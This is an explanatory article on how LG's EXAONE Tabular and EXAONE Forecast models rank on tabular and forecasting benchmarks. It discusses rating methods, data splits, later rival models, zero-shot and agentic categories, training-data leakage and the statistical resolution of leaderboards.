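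Whether EXAONE Tabular or boosted trees take less time overall depends on how many predictions a user needs. Once tuned and trained, CatBoost predicts faster than EXAONE Tabular by 0.26 seconds per 1,000 rows. But tuning and training it on 1,000 labelled rows takes 22 minutes, so it would need to predict about five million new rows to make up that time. These times don't account for the price of hardware. LG AI Research strongly recommends a graphics processor for EXAONE Tabular, whereas boosted trees run well on ordinary computers.

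Eo sums up the trade-off by placing EXAONE Tabular on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other method is at least as good on both accuracy and prediction time and better on one of them. For classification, the frontier in the table runs from TabSwift through TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 to EXAONE Tabular. CatBoost is not on it because TabICLv2 predicts faster and has a higher rating. TabFM is also off it because it was slower than EXAONE Tabular and had a slightly lower rating. For regression, TabFM is at the slow end of the frontier, with 110 more points for 11.5 times the prediction time.

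TabFM is off the classification frontier only because EXAONE Tabular leads it by 13 points, and it would return if its rating rose by 14 points. EXAONE Tabular would remain on the frontier even if TabFM were 50 points ahead, because every faster method in the table is at least 124 points behind EXAONE Tabular on classification and 90 on regression.

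## Does the result hold on other data and against later models?

On other collections of datasets, EXAONE Tabular still beats boosted trees and most earlier foundation models. But it trails TabFM on classification, and its lead over older methods is often smaller than on TabArena. On TabArena, newer models had pushed it to tenth place by October 2026.

### BCCO and TALENT

LG also tested the model on two collections much larger than TabArena. TALENT has 300 datasets, which *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) divides into 120 binary, 80 multiclass and 100 regression problems. Leaving out the 12 with more than ten classes gives the 188 classification and 100 regression datasets that Eo reports. BCCO has 106 classification and 50 regression datasets, many of them with missing values. A team from Stable AI and Tsinghua University in Beijing compiled BCCO and also develops a rival model, LimiX-2. The team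 reran EXAONE Tabular and TabFM on both collections for its September report, *LimiX-2* (2026).

| Datasets | EXAONE Tabular, LG's score | TabFM, LG's score | EXAONE Tabular, Elo in the retest | TabFM, Elo in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCCO, classification | 0.792 | 0.799 | 1,253 | 1,259 |
| BCCO, regression | 0.799 | 0.792 | 1,689 | 1,786 |
| TALENT, classification | 0.857 | 0.863 | 1,357 | 1,449 |
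| TALENT, regression | 0.736 | 0.733 | 1,479 | 1,531 |

LG's test and the retest both put TabFM ahead of EXAONE Tabular on classification. On regression, LG's test ranks EXAONE Tabular first on both collections, while the retest puts TabFM ahead of it on both. LG's margins are very small. Eo calls EXAONE Tabular a "close 2nd" on TALENT classification, where it trails by 0.006, and writes that it surpassed TabFM on TALENT regression, where it leads by 0.003.

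The two regression results can both be correct. Eo does not name the measure behind LG's scores, but for regression it is probably R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for. On a single test set, R² always ranks two models in the same order as root mean squared error, the measure used in the retest. The order can change when testers combine results from many datasets. Suppose TabFM has an R² of 0.91 on each of nine datasets and 0.50 on a tenth, while EXAONE Tabular has 0.90 on each of the nine and 0.70 on the tenth. TabFM wins on nine of the ten datasets, which gives it the higher Elo rating, but its average R² is 0.869, against 0.880 for EXAONE Tabular.

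This is also the most likely reason LG's model leads on regression here but trails on TabArena, which ranks models by Elo. When the LimiX-2 team computed Elo ratings for BCCO and TALENT, TabFM led on regression too, by margins that imply wins on 64 and 57 percent of datasets, respectively. A different choice of datasets could also reverse the order, especially on TabArena, which has only 13 regression problems. Differences in how the two teams ran the models may also have contributed.

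The retest is a better check on multiclass problems than TabArena, which has only eight of them. On TALENT's 68, TabFM reached 1,518 and EXAONE Tabular 1,341, with error bars that do not overlap. That gap implies that TabFM wins on 73 percent of datasets. Even TabICLv2, at 1,346, was level with LG's model. These results give little reason to expect the top-level multiclass performance that LG claimed at launch on other data. They do not directly contradict the claim, because the retest measured accuracy, the share of cases for which the most likely class is correct, whereas TabArena scores the probabilities.

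EXAONE Tabular's classification lead over TabICLv2 also shrinks on these collections. *LimiX-2* reports a lead of 183 points on TabArena, 49 on BCCO and 17 on TALENT. Accuracy is a coarser measure than TabArena's and tends to bring ratings closer together, but that can't fully explain the drop, because TabFM's lead over TabICLv2 fell much less, from 190 points on TabArena to 109 on TALENT. EXAONE Tabular kept more of its lead on regression, although its announced first place was for classification. It led TabICLv2 on regression by 202 points on TabArena, 147 on BCCO and 113 on TALENT.

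*Thinking in Depth* (2026) rated 17 methods on all 300 TALENT datasets. TabFM came first at 1,856, the paper's own method, RETRO, came second at 1,755, and EXAONE Tabular came third at 1,745. By average rank, however, EXAONE Tabular was second at 5.22, behind TabFM at 3.99 and ahead of RETRO at 5.41. TabArena's way of fitting ratings would not produce that disagreement. The paper's error bars measure how much the ratings change with the order of the datasets, so it seems to update them one dataset at a time, as in chess. The average rank does not depend on that order, so it is the safer guide.

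*OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) reports less favourable results for EXAONE Tabular. In one of its classification comparisons, the model has a rating of 1,040, slightly below TabICLv2 (1,054) and far below Kumo Tabular Large (1,338), a newer model from NVIDIA.

### ScoringBench

ScoringBench tests the accuracy of both a regression model's single best guess and its whole predicted distribution. It draws at most 3,000 rows from each dataset and uses five-fold cross-validation. LG's results cover 102 datasets. Eo reports that EXAONE Tabular had the best average rank on R², root mean squared error and CRPS, which measures error in the predicted distribution.

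| Model | Average rank by R² | Average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.75 | 6.07 |
| TabPFN-3 | 10.03 | 6.16 |
| Nori-30M | 14.90 | 11.59 |
| TabICLv2 | 15.99 | 11.88 |
| CatBoost | 33.52 | 34.62 |

These ranks come from a pool of 51 entries, according to LG AI Research. The 28 models that Eo mentions are only the ones in LG's chart. An average rank of 6.07 means about five other entries did better on average, so the first place reflects steady results more than frequent wins. On CRPS, the lead over TabPFN-3 is less than 0.1 in average rank.

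LG's table covers the model families that appear in both its TabArena and its ScoringBench results. TabFM is missing, apparently because it had no entry on ScoringBench at the time. LG's clearest first place on regression therefore doesn't include a comparison with TabFM, its closest rival.

EXAONE Tabular did not hold first place for long. By October, the leaderboard had 62 entries on 101 datasets, and *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reported an average CRPS rank of 1.84 for Kumo Tabular Large. The three Kumo models and LimiX-2 took the first four places, so EXAONE Tabular could be no higher than fifth.

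### New groups and later dates

Most of these benchmarks, like TabArena, hide rows at random, which suits only some uses. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same table of transactions. Alice wants to find past fraud that investigators missed. Her unlabelled rows come from the same period as her labelled ones, so a random split suits her. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs a test in which every hidden transaction is later than every labelled one.

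BeyondArena, the paper's benchmark from June 2026, includes both kinds of problem. Its curators chose 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates. Qu and colleagues count 103 with random splits, 21 split by time and 18 by group. In a grouped split, all rows from one customer, hospital or factory go into either the training set or the test set, so the model has to predict for groups absent from the training set.

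Such splits are harder because they remove shortcuts. Suppose a faulty electrolyte ruined every battery cell in one batch, and all the cells in that batch have a voltage of 3.67 V. A random split puts some of them among the labelled rows, and a model can then identify the others by their voltage. If the entire batch is in the test set, the model has to rely on relationships that hold across batches, such as the link between heat and defects. A split by time is also harder because patterns can change. If the factory switches suppliers in February, a pattern from January may no longer hold in March. In-context models are trained on few examples of such changes, because generators like TabPFN's use the same mechanism to produce the labelled and unlabelled rows of a table.

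The wrong kind of split can change which model appears to be best. BeyondArena tested two grouped datasets with both random and grouped splits. About a quarter of model pairs changed order between the splits on one dataset, and a fifth on the other.

The study found that foundation models did best on small tables with random splits, while older methods, tuned for each dataset, were still ahead on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. Foundation models also trailed on data split by time, mostly because those datasets tend to be larger. Of these, 57 percent have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 percent of the others. Once the researchers accounted for size, the split by time made no significant difference.

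EXAONE Tabular came out after that study. It ranks ninth of 41 entries in Cheng and colleagues' October 2026 results, with a rating of 1,246, which is not comparable with TabArena's ratings.

| Method | All (142) | Classification (98) | Regression (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular Large | 1,429 | 1,405 | 1,498 |
| TabFM | 1,274 | 1,295 | 1,234 |
| EXAONE Tabular | 1,246 | 1,246 | 1,248 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,225 | 1,206 | 1,274 |
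| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,150 | 1,143 | 1,170 |

Here TabFM leads on classification and EXAONE Tabular on regression, the reverse of the August order on TabArena. Both leads are small. TabFM's 49 points on classification imply that it beats EXAONE Tabular on 57 percent of datasets, and EXAONE Tabular's 14 points on regression imply that it beats TabFM on 52 percent. However, TabFM's average gap to the best method on regression was slightly smaller, at 8.0 percent against 8.2 for EXAONE Tabular. The available tests evidently can't settle which of the two models is better on regression.

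The comparison with older methods matters more to a firm that already uses boosted trees. On TabArena in October, EXAONE Tabular led LightGBM by 331 points, which implies wins on 87 percent of datasets. On BeyondArena its lead is 96 points, which implies wins on 63 percent. RealMLP, a neural network that users train on each dataset, is only 20 points behind overall and is ahead on regression. BeyondArena also tunes these older methods less than TabArena does, trying 25 random settings instead of 200, so more tuning might narrow the gap.

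EXAONE Tabular's limits may explain part of the difference. BeyondArena's tables have up to a million training rows and more than 22,000 columns, while the classification model accepts at most 100 columns and uses only a sample of the rows in very long tables. Nearly three quarters of the datasets are split randomly into training and test data, so ninth place is weak evidence about how the model would do in a new factory or a later year.

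### From first place to tenth

Cheng and colleagues also printed TabArena's ratings from October 2026, when the leaderboard had 99 entries.

| Place | Model | Overall | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kumo Tabular Large | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| 2 | LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| 3 | Kumo Tabular Medium | 1,898 | 1,873 | 2,250 |
| 4 | TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
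| 5 | Kumo Tabular Small | 1,797 | 1,776 | 2,118 |
| 6 | TabFM | 1,781 | 1,778 | 2,003 |
| 7 | Causilo | 1,780 | 1,770 | 2,039 |
| 8 | TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 1,772 | 1,780 | 1,950 |
| 9 | Mitra-v2 | 1,761 | 1,757 | 1,988 |
| 10 | EXAONE Tabular | 1,742 | 1,754 | 1,896 |

EXAONE Tabular fell from second to tenth overall because eight new entries joined above it. These come from five developers, since three are sizes of Kumo Tabular and two are versions of TabPFN-3.5. EXAONE Tabular was also tenth on classification, and it was eleventh on regression, where TabAbax passed it too. Each of its three ratings was within about 13 points of its August value.

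EXAONE Tabular's overall rating is 1,742, with an error bar from 1,692 to 1,810. That range includes the ratings of all the models in fifth to tenth place, so the order among those six is uncertain. The top four models are rated above it. On classification, Kumo Tabular Large leads EXAONE Tabular by 166 points, which implies that it wins on 72 percent of datasets.

New entries alone do not account for TabFM, which was 13 points behind on classification in LG's table and 24 points ahead in October. Someone may have rerun one of the models and got different errors, but none of the published reports mentions a rerun. The leaderboard's growth is documented, and it can reverse the order of two models even if their own errors stay the same. TabFM was already ahead in September, by 1,759 to 1,752 in *LimiX-2*, which took the results of existing models from the leaderboard.

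Adding LimiX-2 to the leaderboard gave TabFM more wins than it gave EXAONE Tabular. Across all of TabArena, TabFM won 28.6 percent of its contests with LimiX-2, while EXAONE Tabular won only 11.9 percent. Other strong entries probably had the same effect, because TabFM comes first or close to first on more datasets. On classification, its harmonic rank, which rewards such results, was 3.1 in October, against 7.0 for EXAONE Tabular. Their average ranks were much closer, at 12.8 and 14.0. EXAONE Tabular benefits more when the leaderboard has many weaker entries that it can beat consistently.

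AutoGluon, which combines many kinds of model, has also caught up. EXAONE Tabular had beaten version 1.5, but in the September ratings the non-commercial setting of version 1.6 scored 1,787 overall, compared with 1,746 for LG's model. A second setting of version 1.6 scored 1,737.

The October ranking doesn't hold on every benchmark. Mitra-v2, a foundation model with 77 million parameters, was ahead of EXAONE Tabular on TabArena but well behind it in the LimiX-2 team's tests, by 124 points on TALENT and 105 on BCCO. EXAONE Tabular came fourth of 19 methods on both collections, behind LimiX-2, TabFM and AutoGluon. LG has not released a newer model in response, and its model page lists only version 1 of the classifier and the regressor.

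### What the newer leaders do differently

Among the newer models, Kumo Tabular compresses each row into a single vector, as TabICL does, while LimiX-2 keeps a token for every entry, as EXAONE Tabular does. Their success suggests that this design choice does not determine the ranking.

Most recent models that compress rows pass information between columns and rows several times before compressing. TabICL finishes its attention within columns before it starts on rows, so it encodes a battery cell's temperature without using its voltage. Kumo Tabular alternates between the two directions four times in its small version and six times in the others. Qu, who had led the work on TabICL, and colleagues built Kumo Tabular from TabICLv2 by adding one change at a time. Of the changes to the network's design, alternation brought the largest improvement on 36 of TabArena's classification datasets.

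Causilo, from Nums AI, makes two such passes and has about as many parameters as TabICL, yet it scores 1,780 points on TabArena against TabFM's 1,781. Cheng and colleagues infer that extra parameters are more useful before compression than after it. But alternation can't explain why these models beat EXAONE Tabular, which already alternates in all 12 of its layers.

Kumo Tabular Small is a more informative comparison because it is close to EXAONE Tabular in size, with about 27 million parameters for classification against 21 million. It leads by 222 rating points on regression but only 22 on classification, so LG's design is still competitive for its size on the task where it once ranked first. The medium and large versions of Kumo Tabular, with 61 and 214 million parameters, rate 97 and 145 points higher than the small version on classification. They also trained on more artificial tables,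 so size may not explain the whole gain.

NVIDIA's generator adds several features of real tables:

- Measurements contain noise that varies from row to row.
- In 30 percent of tables, some columns move together, like the answers to related questions in a survey.
- About a quarter of tables have missing values, for reasons such as an instrument that can't record readings outside its range.
- Some regression targets have a few very large values, as prices do.

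Kumo Tabular replaces each missing value with an estimate and adds a learned signal that the value was missing. EXAONE Tabular's documentation does not describe such a signal.

Kumo Tabular's training starts with tables of 1,024 rows and continues with longer ones. The second stage, with up to 10,240 rows, raised the ratings on TabArena and BeyondArena by 65 to 170 points, depending on the model's size. A third stage, with up to 60,000 rows, added at most 23 points. The second stage also introduced some of the more realistic features, so the gain does not come from length alone. Training one large model took about 11,600 GPU hours, compared with 800 for a small one. NVIDIA has published the generator and the training code, so other researchers can test which parts matter, which they cannot do with LG's.

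LimiX-2 is closer to EXAONE Tabular in structure but larger. It has 24 layers instead of 12 and represents each entry with 256 numbers instead of 192. Each row's label gets four tokens, and labels have their own set of parameters, which gives the network more capacity for prediction.

LimiX-2's training task is also broader. The program hides some of the measurements as well as labels, and the network has to reconstruct both. With the battery table, it might have to work out a cell's voltage from its temperature and the other cells. One trained model can therefore classify, predict numbers and fill gaps, whereas LG needs separate models for classification and regression. The broader task alone probably doesn't explain LimiX-2's rating, because the original LimiX trained in a similar way and had only 1,344 points on TabArena in September.

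Kumo Tabular Large made predictions about 36 times faster than LimiX-2 on the same type of graphics processor. The two are practically tied on TabArena, where Kumo Tabular Large has a slightly higher Elo rating but won 49 percent of their direct comparisons. On BeyondArena, LimiX-2 dropped to seventh place, and the strongest model from another developer was TabPFN-3.5, which also alternates between columns and rows before compressing them. Kumo Tabular Large won 67 percent of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5 there and predicted about 1.7 times faster.

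NVIDIA's lead with Kumo Tabular Large also has caveats. David Holzmüller, one of the model's developers, is a maintainer of TabArena. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's error bar overlaps that of its strongest outside rival on all six Elo leaderboards they examined. The model ranks lowest on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, which also gave earlier foundation models trouble.

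## How did EXAONE Forecast come first on GIFT-Eval?

EXAONE Forecast's first place is harder to examine than EXAONE Tabular's. LG has published a technical post, software documentation and test results for the tabular model, but its August announcement gave no architecture, size or scores for the forecasting model. Other sources partly make up for this. Google has described how a rival model works, Salesforce has published its rules for calling a model zero-shot, and two research teams have analysed leaderboard scores that include a second LG entry, EXAONE-Forecast-Agent.

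### How a model forecasts a series it has never seen

The air-conditioner shop's monthly sales ranged from 30,000 units in February to 165,000 in July. A forecasting model first rescales the series, often by subtracting the average (69,250) and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread (45,700). July's 165,000 becomes 2.1 and January's 31,000 becomes −0.8. A chain that sold ten times as many air conditioners would have the same rescaled series, so the model can treat the two alike. At the end, the software reverses the calculation, so a forecast of −0.8 for next January means 69,250 − 0.8 × 45,700, or about 33,000 units.

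The model then cuts the past into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values, and turns each patch into one token. Patches of four months would turn the shop's year into three tokens, with the summer peak in the second. Google's newest forecasting model, described in *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), uses patches of 32 time steps. Patches save a lot of computation. At that size, a history of 15,360 steps makes 480 patches, and comparing every pair of patches takes about 230,000 comparisons, compared with 236 million for every pair of steps.

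TimesFM-3 is a transformer with two kinds of attention. Attention across time lets each patch draw on earlier patches of the same series but not later ones. Attention across series lets the sales of one product inform the forecast for another. The model alternates between the two, much as EXAONE Tabular alternates between columns and rows. Users can also enter information known in advance, such as planned promotions. In Google's example, the model infers from past data that promotions raise sales by about 20 percent and adds that to the forecast for each promotion day.

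The model forecasts by appending blank placeholders for the coming steps and filling them all in at once. Earlier versions of TimesFM predicted one patch and added it to the history before predicting the next, so early errors carried over into later forecasts. For each future step, TimesFM-3 gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for January demand are 27,000, 33,000 and 41,000 units, a shop that accepts a one-in-ten risk of running out would stock 41,000.

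None of this changes the model's parameters. The model uses the series' own past the way EXAONE Tabular uses labelled rows. Google had already trained the 330 million parameters on more than a trillion time points from real and artificial series.

The next table lists current versions of four well-known model families. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares them in eight categories on GIFT-Eval's short-horizon problems. A relative error of 1 means a model did no better than the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

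| Family | Developer | Version | Relative error, best to worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | Google | TimesFM-3, August 2026 | 0.51 to 0.70 |
| Chronos | Amazon | Chronos-2, October 2025 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Toto | Datadog | Toto 2.0, May 2026 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Moirai | Salesforce | Moirai 2.0, November 2025 | 0.57 to 0.80 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error of the four models in six categories and Toto 2.0 had the lowest in the other two, but the top three were close.

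### What GIFT-Eval contains

*GIFT-EVAL* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) combines 23 datasets with about 144,000 series and 177 million observations. The intervals between observations range from ten seconds to a year. The benchmark has 97 configurations, each defined by a dataset, an interval and a forecast horizon.

| Domain | Series | Observations (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 99,974 | 25.3 |
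| Nature | 32,618 | 3.2 |
| Sales | 3,717 | 0.7 |
| Web and cloud operations | 3,524 | 16.6 |
| Energy | 2,036 | 74.1 |
| Transport | 1,341 | 38.0 |
| Healthcare | 1,036 | 0.1 |

The observation counts in this table come from the paper's own breakdown, but they add up to 158 million rather than 177 million. Sources also differ on the number of datasets. Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval Time Series Forecasting Leaderboard* gives 24, while *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) gives 28, apparently because it counts the parts of some collections separately.

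Every configuration has the same weight in the ranking, regardless of how many series it contains. Economics and finance accounts for 69 percent of the series but only six configurations, so it gets about 6 percent of the weight. A high rank on GIFT-Eval is therefore weak evidence that a model forecasts economic series well.

Some well-known datasets, such as those from the M4 forecasting competition, already had an established horizon. For the others, Aksu and colleagues set a short horizon, then multiplied it by 10 to get a medium one and by 15 to get a long one. In hourly data, a short horizon of 48 steps (2 days) gives a medium horizon of 480 steps (20 days) and a long horizon of 720 steps (30 days). Of the 97 configurations, 55 use the short horizon.

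GIFT-Eval reserves the last 10 percent of each dataset for testing. The model forecasts a stretch as long as the horizon, then receives the true values for that stretch as additional history and forecasts the next one. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues, 2026) counts 371,330 such forecasts across the benchmark.

When GIFT-Eval appeared, foundation models led in most domains, but the best model at medium and long horizons was PatchTST, a neural network that users train separately on each dataset. Aksu and colleagues attributed the foundation models' weaker results at those horizons to forecasting step by step, a method Google has since dropped.

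### From forecast errors to a rank

GIFT-Eval's main measure for single-number forecasts is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It is the forecasts' average error divided by the average error that simply repeating past values would have produced on the known history.

Suppose the past values are 10, 12, 14 and 16. The model forecasts 17 and 19, and the outcomes are 18 and 20, so its average error is 1. Repeating the previous value would have missed by 2 each time within the history, so MASE is 1/2, or 0.5. For seasonal data, the seasonal naive forecast replaces repeating the previous value.

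Salesforce then divides the model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same test period. In the example, which has no seasons, the naive forecast is 16 for both steps. It misses by 2 and 4, an average of 3, so its MASE is 1.5. The model's scaled error is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, so its errors were on average a third as large as the naive forecast's. Salesforce scales CRPS, the measure for a whole predicted distribution, in the same way.

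There are two ways to combine the results from the 97 configurations. *TW3Cast* (2026), which describes another entry, ranks all entries by MASE on each configuration, then averages each entry's 97 ranks. The other way is to take the geometric mean of each entry's scaled errors. Aksu and colleagues ranked models by CRPS and used a percentage error for single-number forecasts. Salesforce later replaced the percentage error with MASE, and since August 2025 the leaderboard has sorted entries by their average MASE rank.

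The two methods can give different results, as in this invented example with five entries and two configurations. Three entries tied for second place each get rank 2.

| Entry | Scaled error, first | Scaled error, second | Average rank | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.600 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Q | 0.610 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.65 |
| Three others | 0.605 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 0.76 |

Q is barely worse than P on the first configuration and far better on the second, so it has the lower geometric mean. But three other entries score between P and Q on the first configuration, so Q ranks fifth there and P has the better average rank. Without those three entries, P and Q would tie on average rank.

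### What "zero-shot" and "agentic" mean

Salesforce introduced both labels in August 2025. *GIFT-EVAL*, Salesforce AI Research's guide to the benchmark's software, lists them among the six types that developers can choose from.

| Type | Salesforce's definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Statistical | traditional methods |
| Deep-learning | neural networks trained from scratch |
| Pretrained | foundation models trained once and applied unchanged to every dataset |
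| Zero-shot | pretrained models with no GIFT-Eval datasets in their training data |
| Fine-tuned | pretrained models trained further on each dataset |
| Agentic | multi-step systems in which agents or language models reason about, generate or select forecasts |

Agentic entries forecast the same series as the other entries and differ only in method, so The Asia Business Daily was wrong to describe the category as a test of work automation.

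Salesforce calls training on test data leakage. A zero-shot model must have no leakage, and it must also not have trained on the earlier 90 percent of any GIFT-Eval dataset. Suppose one dataset records the electricity use of 300 households over three years. A model trained on the first 90 percent of the data was not trained on the test values, so its developers can truthfully declare that there is no leakage. But it has learned patterns in these households' electricity use, so it does not count as zero-shot.

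The two conditions restrict training data by dataset but not by date. A model could learn about a heat wave from one utility's records, then forecast a neighbouring utility's demand for the same week, and still meet both conditions. A real forecaster would not have any records from the week being forecast.

Developers run the tests on their own computers and submit one file with the scores and another declaring the model's type, whether test data leaked and whether their code is public. The guide describes no procedure for checking either file. TabArena's maintainers, by contrast, review the code and repeat some of the tests before adding an entry to their main leaderboard. EXAONE Forecast's zero-shot label is LG's own statement about its training data. There is no evidence that the label is false, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what the data were.

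Overlap between training and test data is a known problem in forecasting, because good public datasets are scarce and many developers use the same ones. Aksu and colleagues found that the training data of the original TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai all overlapped with GIFT-Eval. In September 2026, 17 of GIFT-Eval's 130 registered entries declared leakage, none of them in the top ten. Sikder and Pillutla count 74 results on another leaderboard, Chronos Benchmark II, that were flagged because the model had trained on the dataset it was tested on.

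Researchers deal with the problem in several ways:

- Aksu and colleagues published GiftEvalPretrain, a training collection of 88 datasets and about 230 billion observations that does not overlap with the test data.
- *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) repeats its comparison on 74 of the 97 configurations, apparently those that do not overlap with training data, and reaches the same conclusion.
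- *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026), as its title indicates, does without real training series altogether.

Training data that doesn't overlap with one benchmark's test data may still overlap with another's. According to Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, TimesFM-3's developers removed the datasets that overlap with another benchmark, fev-bench, from GiftEvalPretrain before training the model on it.

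### What LG has disclosed about the model

이 names six fields as sources of EXAONE Forecast's real training data, and they match all of GIFT-Eval's seven domains except nature. GiftEvalPretrain also covers seven domains, so LG may have used it, as Google did. Salesforce's rules allow models to train on it, and doing so would make the zero-shot label easier to believe. But LG has not named its datasets, and the match could also come from how LG described them.

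The simulated part of the training data is on the scale of two trillion ("2조 개 규모"). The word 개 is a general counter, so it is unclear from the Korean whether LG counted whole series or single values. The Asia Business Daily translated the phrase as two trillion time series.

The two trillion are far more likely to be single values than whole series. Two trillion series of only 100 values each would contain 200 trillion values and take up about 800 terabytes at four bytes per value. GiftEvalPretrain, by comparison, has 4.5 million series averaging about 51,000 observations each. If LG counted values, the size of its simulated data is large but plausible, at up to twice that of TimesFM-3's whole training collection, which Google puts at more than one trillion time points.

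LG says the mixture of real and simulated data helps the model handle changes that have never happened before. This is a sensible reason to use simulated data, since a program can generate price shocks or demand collapses unlike any on record. However, GIFT-Eval does not test this ability separately, and LG has not published a comparison of versions trained with and without the simulated data.

LG's announcement also doesn't give the number of parameters, the type of network, the longest history the model accepts or how it was simulated, or say whether the model can use several related series at once. Without these details, we can't tell whether the first place came from the data, the network or the computing budget. Researchers can at least partly answer that question for some tabular models.

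LG's closest publicly described design is EXAONE Finance, from September 2026. Its network uses no attention, and the computation it needs grows linearly with the length and number of the series. Doubling the history doubles the computation, whereas comparing all pairs of time steps would quadruple it. LG has not said that EXAONE Forecast works the same way, and the two models may have little in common.

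### First among zero-shot models

LG made the claim on 7 August 2026. None of the press reports gives the model's MASE, CRPS or average rank, or says how far ahead it was. They also differ on which rivals it beat. The Investor wrote that it outperformed models from Google and Alibaba in the zero-shot category. 이 mentions the two companies in connection with second place in the agentic category, but uses a particle meaning "also" that allows both readings. No report names the Google or Alibaba models.

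Google made a competing claim on 31 August. According to Jain and Sen, TimesFM-3 ranked first on GIFT-Eval among pretrained foundation models, for both single-number and probabilistic forecasts. Under Salesforce's definitions, that group includes zero-shot models such as LG's.

Both claims can be true. TimesFM-3 came out more than three weeks after LG's announcement and may have overtaken EXAONE Forecast. Google's chart caption also limits the comparison to "replicable" models, which presumably means those with public code, so Google may have left LG's model out.

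Using scores from 7 September, Sikder and Pillutla list the leader by geometric mean and the entries whose distance from it could be due to chance, 17 in all. TimesFM-3 is on the list, and the only entry with EXAONE in its name is LG's agent. This suggests that TimesFM-3 had passed LG's zero-shot model by then, but doesn't prove it, because a model that trails the leader by a small but very consistent margin would also drop off the list.

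GIFT-Eval's many filters make first places fairly common. IBM Research announced two in one blog post. One of its models led in single-number forecasts among zero-shot, replicable models without leakage, and another led in probabilistic forecasts among replicable, non-agentic models without leakage. LG's category is broader than the first of these because it doesn't require public code. The reports don't say whether LG's model led by MASE, by CRPS or by both.

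### Second among agentic systems

Much more is public about EXAONE-Forecast-Agent. Chen and colleagues give these average MASE ranks for 25 September 2026, including one for their own system, TeeMoE.

| Place | Entry | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | STRIDE + Synapse | 15.4 |
| 2 | EXAONE-Forecast-Agent | 19.9 |
| 3 | TeeMoE | 20.0 |
| 4 | TW3Cast | 20.3 |
| 5 | LS-MoE | 20.4 |
| 15 | TimesFM-3 | 29.2 |
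| 38 | Toto 2.0 | 46.1 |
| 46 | Chronos-2 | 49.7 |

Seven weeks after the announcement, LG's agent was still second. Even the leader ranked about 15th on a typical configuration, because no entry does well on all of them.

That variation is what agentic systems exploit. Instead of relying on one forecaster, they select or combine several for each series. TeeMoE shows how much this can achieve:

1. Eight existing forecasters each predict the series. A plain average of their forecasts has an average rank of 31.4, worse than TimesFM-3 alone.
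2. A set of boosted trees predicts which forecasters will do best on this series and gives them more weight. The rank improves to 22.6.
3. TeeMoE blends the result with a public ensemble of ten models, which brings the rank to 20.7.
4. A language model looks at where the forecasters disagree and makes a small correction. The final rank is 20.0.

Most of the improvement comes from choosing the weights well, and the language model adds little. LG has not said which forecasters its agent combines, how it weights them or whether it uses a language model. The agent's second place is weak evidence about EXAONE Forecast on its own, because the model may be only one of several that the agent combines.

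The rules also allow agentic entries to use data that zero-shot models can't, as long as no test data leaks. Chen and colleagues trained part of TeeMoE on 4,096 examples from GIFT-Eval's training data, and TW3Cast's developers fine-tuned several forecasters on the training data. This extra data may explain some of the gap between the agents and TimesFM-3.

On 7 September, the top ten entries on GIFT-Eval, including LG's agent, were all agentic. Nine of the ten had no public code for reproducing their results, according to their own declarations.

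### How firm is second place?

Sikder and Pillutla set out to measure the smallest difference that GIFT-Eval can detect. Its 97 configurations come from only 28 datasets, four of which supply eight configurations each. A model that forecasts a dataset well at one horizon tends to do well at the others, so the 97 results provide far fewer than 97 independent pieces of evidence.

They define the leaderboard's resolution as the smallest true difference that a standard 5 percent significance test would detect four times out of five. For the top ten on 7 September, the resolution was 6.8 rank places. The typical gap between neighbouring models was 0.9 places, and the whole top ten covered 11. GIFT-Eval would need about 1,342 datasets to detect a typical gap that reliably.

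| EXAONE-Forecast-Agent compared with | Difference in average rank | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE with Synapse (1st) | 4.25 behind | from 10.89 behind to 2.40 ahead |
| LS-MoE (3rd) | 0.44 ahead | from 6.68 behind to 7.57 ahead |

Both intervals include zero, so LG's agent could have come first or third with a different, equally reasonable choice of datasets. These three entries have the best average ranks, but the evidence is not strong enough to order them.

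LG's agent came first by geometric mean, a better result than the one LG announced. This indicates that STRIDE finished ahead more often, while LG's agent had slightly smaller errors overall. But the lead is just as uncertain. Seventeen entries might match the leader by this measure, or 16 under a stricter test, and both groups include TimesFM-3, a single model that anyone can download. The scores therefore do not show that LG's agent forecasts better than a good pretrained model used alone.

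Average rank also depends on which other entries are on the leaderboard, as the example of P and Q showed. Between 7 September and 13 November, new entries reversed the order of two top-ten entries eight times, although neither of the two had changed. Seven of those reversals were between EXAONE-Forecast-Agent and an entry called limix_moe. New entries don't affect an existing entry's geometric mean, which depends only on its own errors and those of the seasonal naive forecast.

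By mid-November the leaderboard had grown to 170 entries, and its resolution was 17.3 rank places. The added entries had shrunk the typical gap between neighbours to 0.5 places without adding any evidence for their order.

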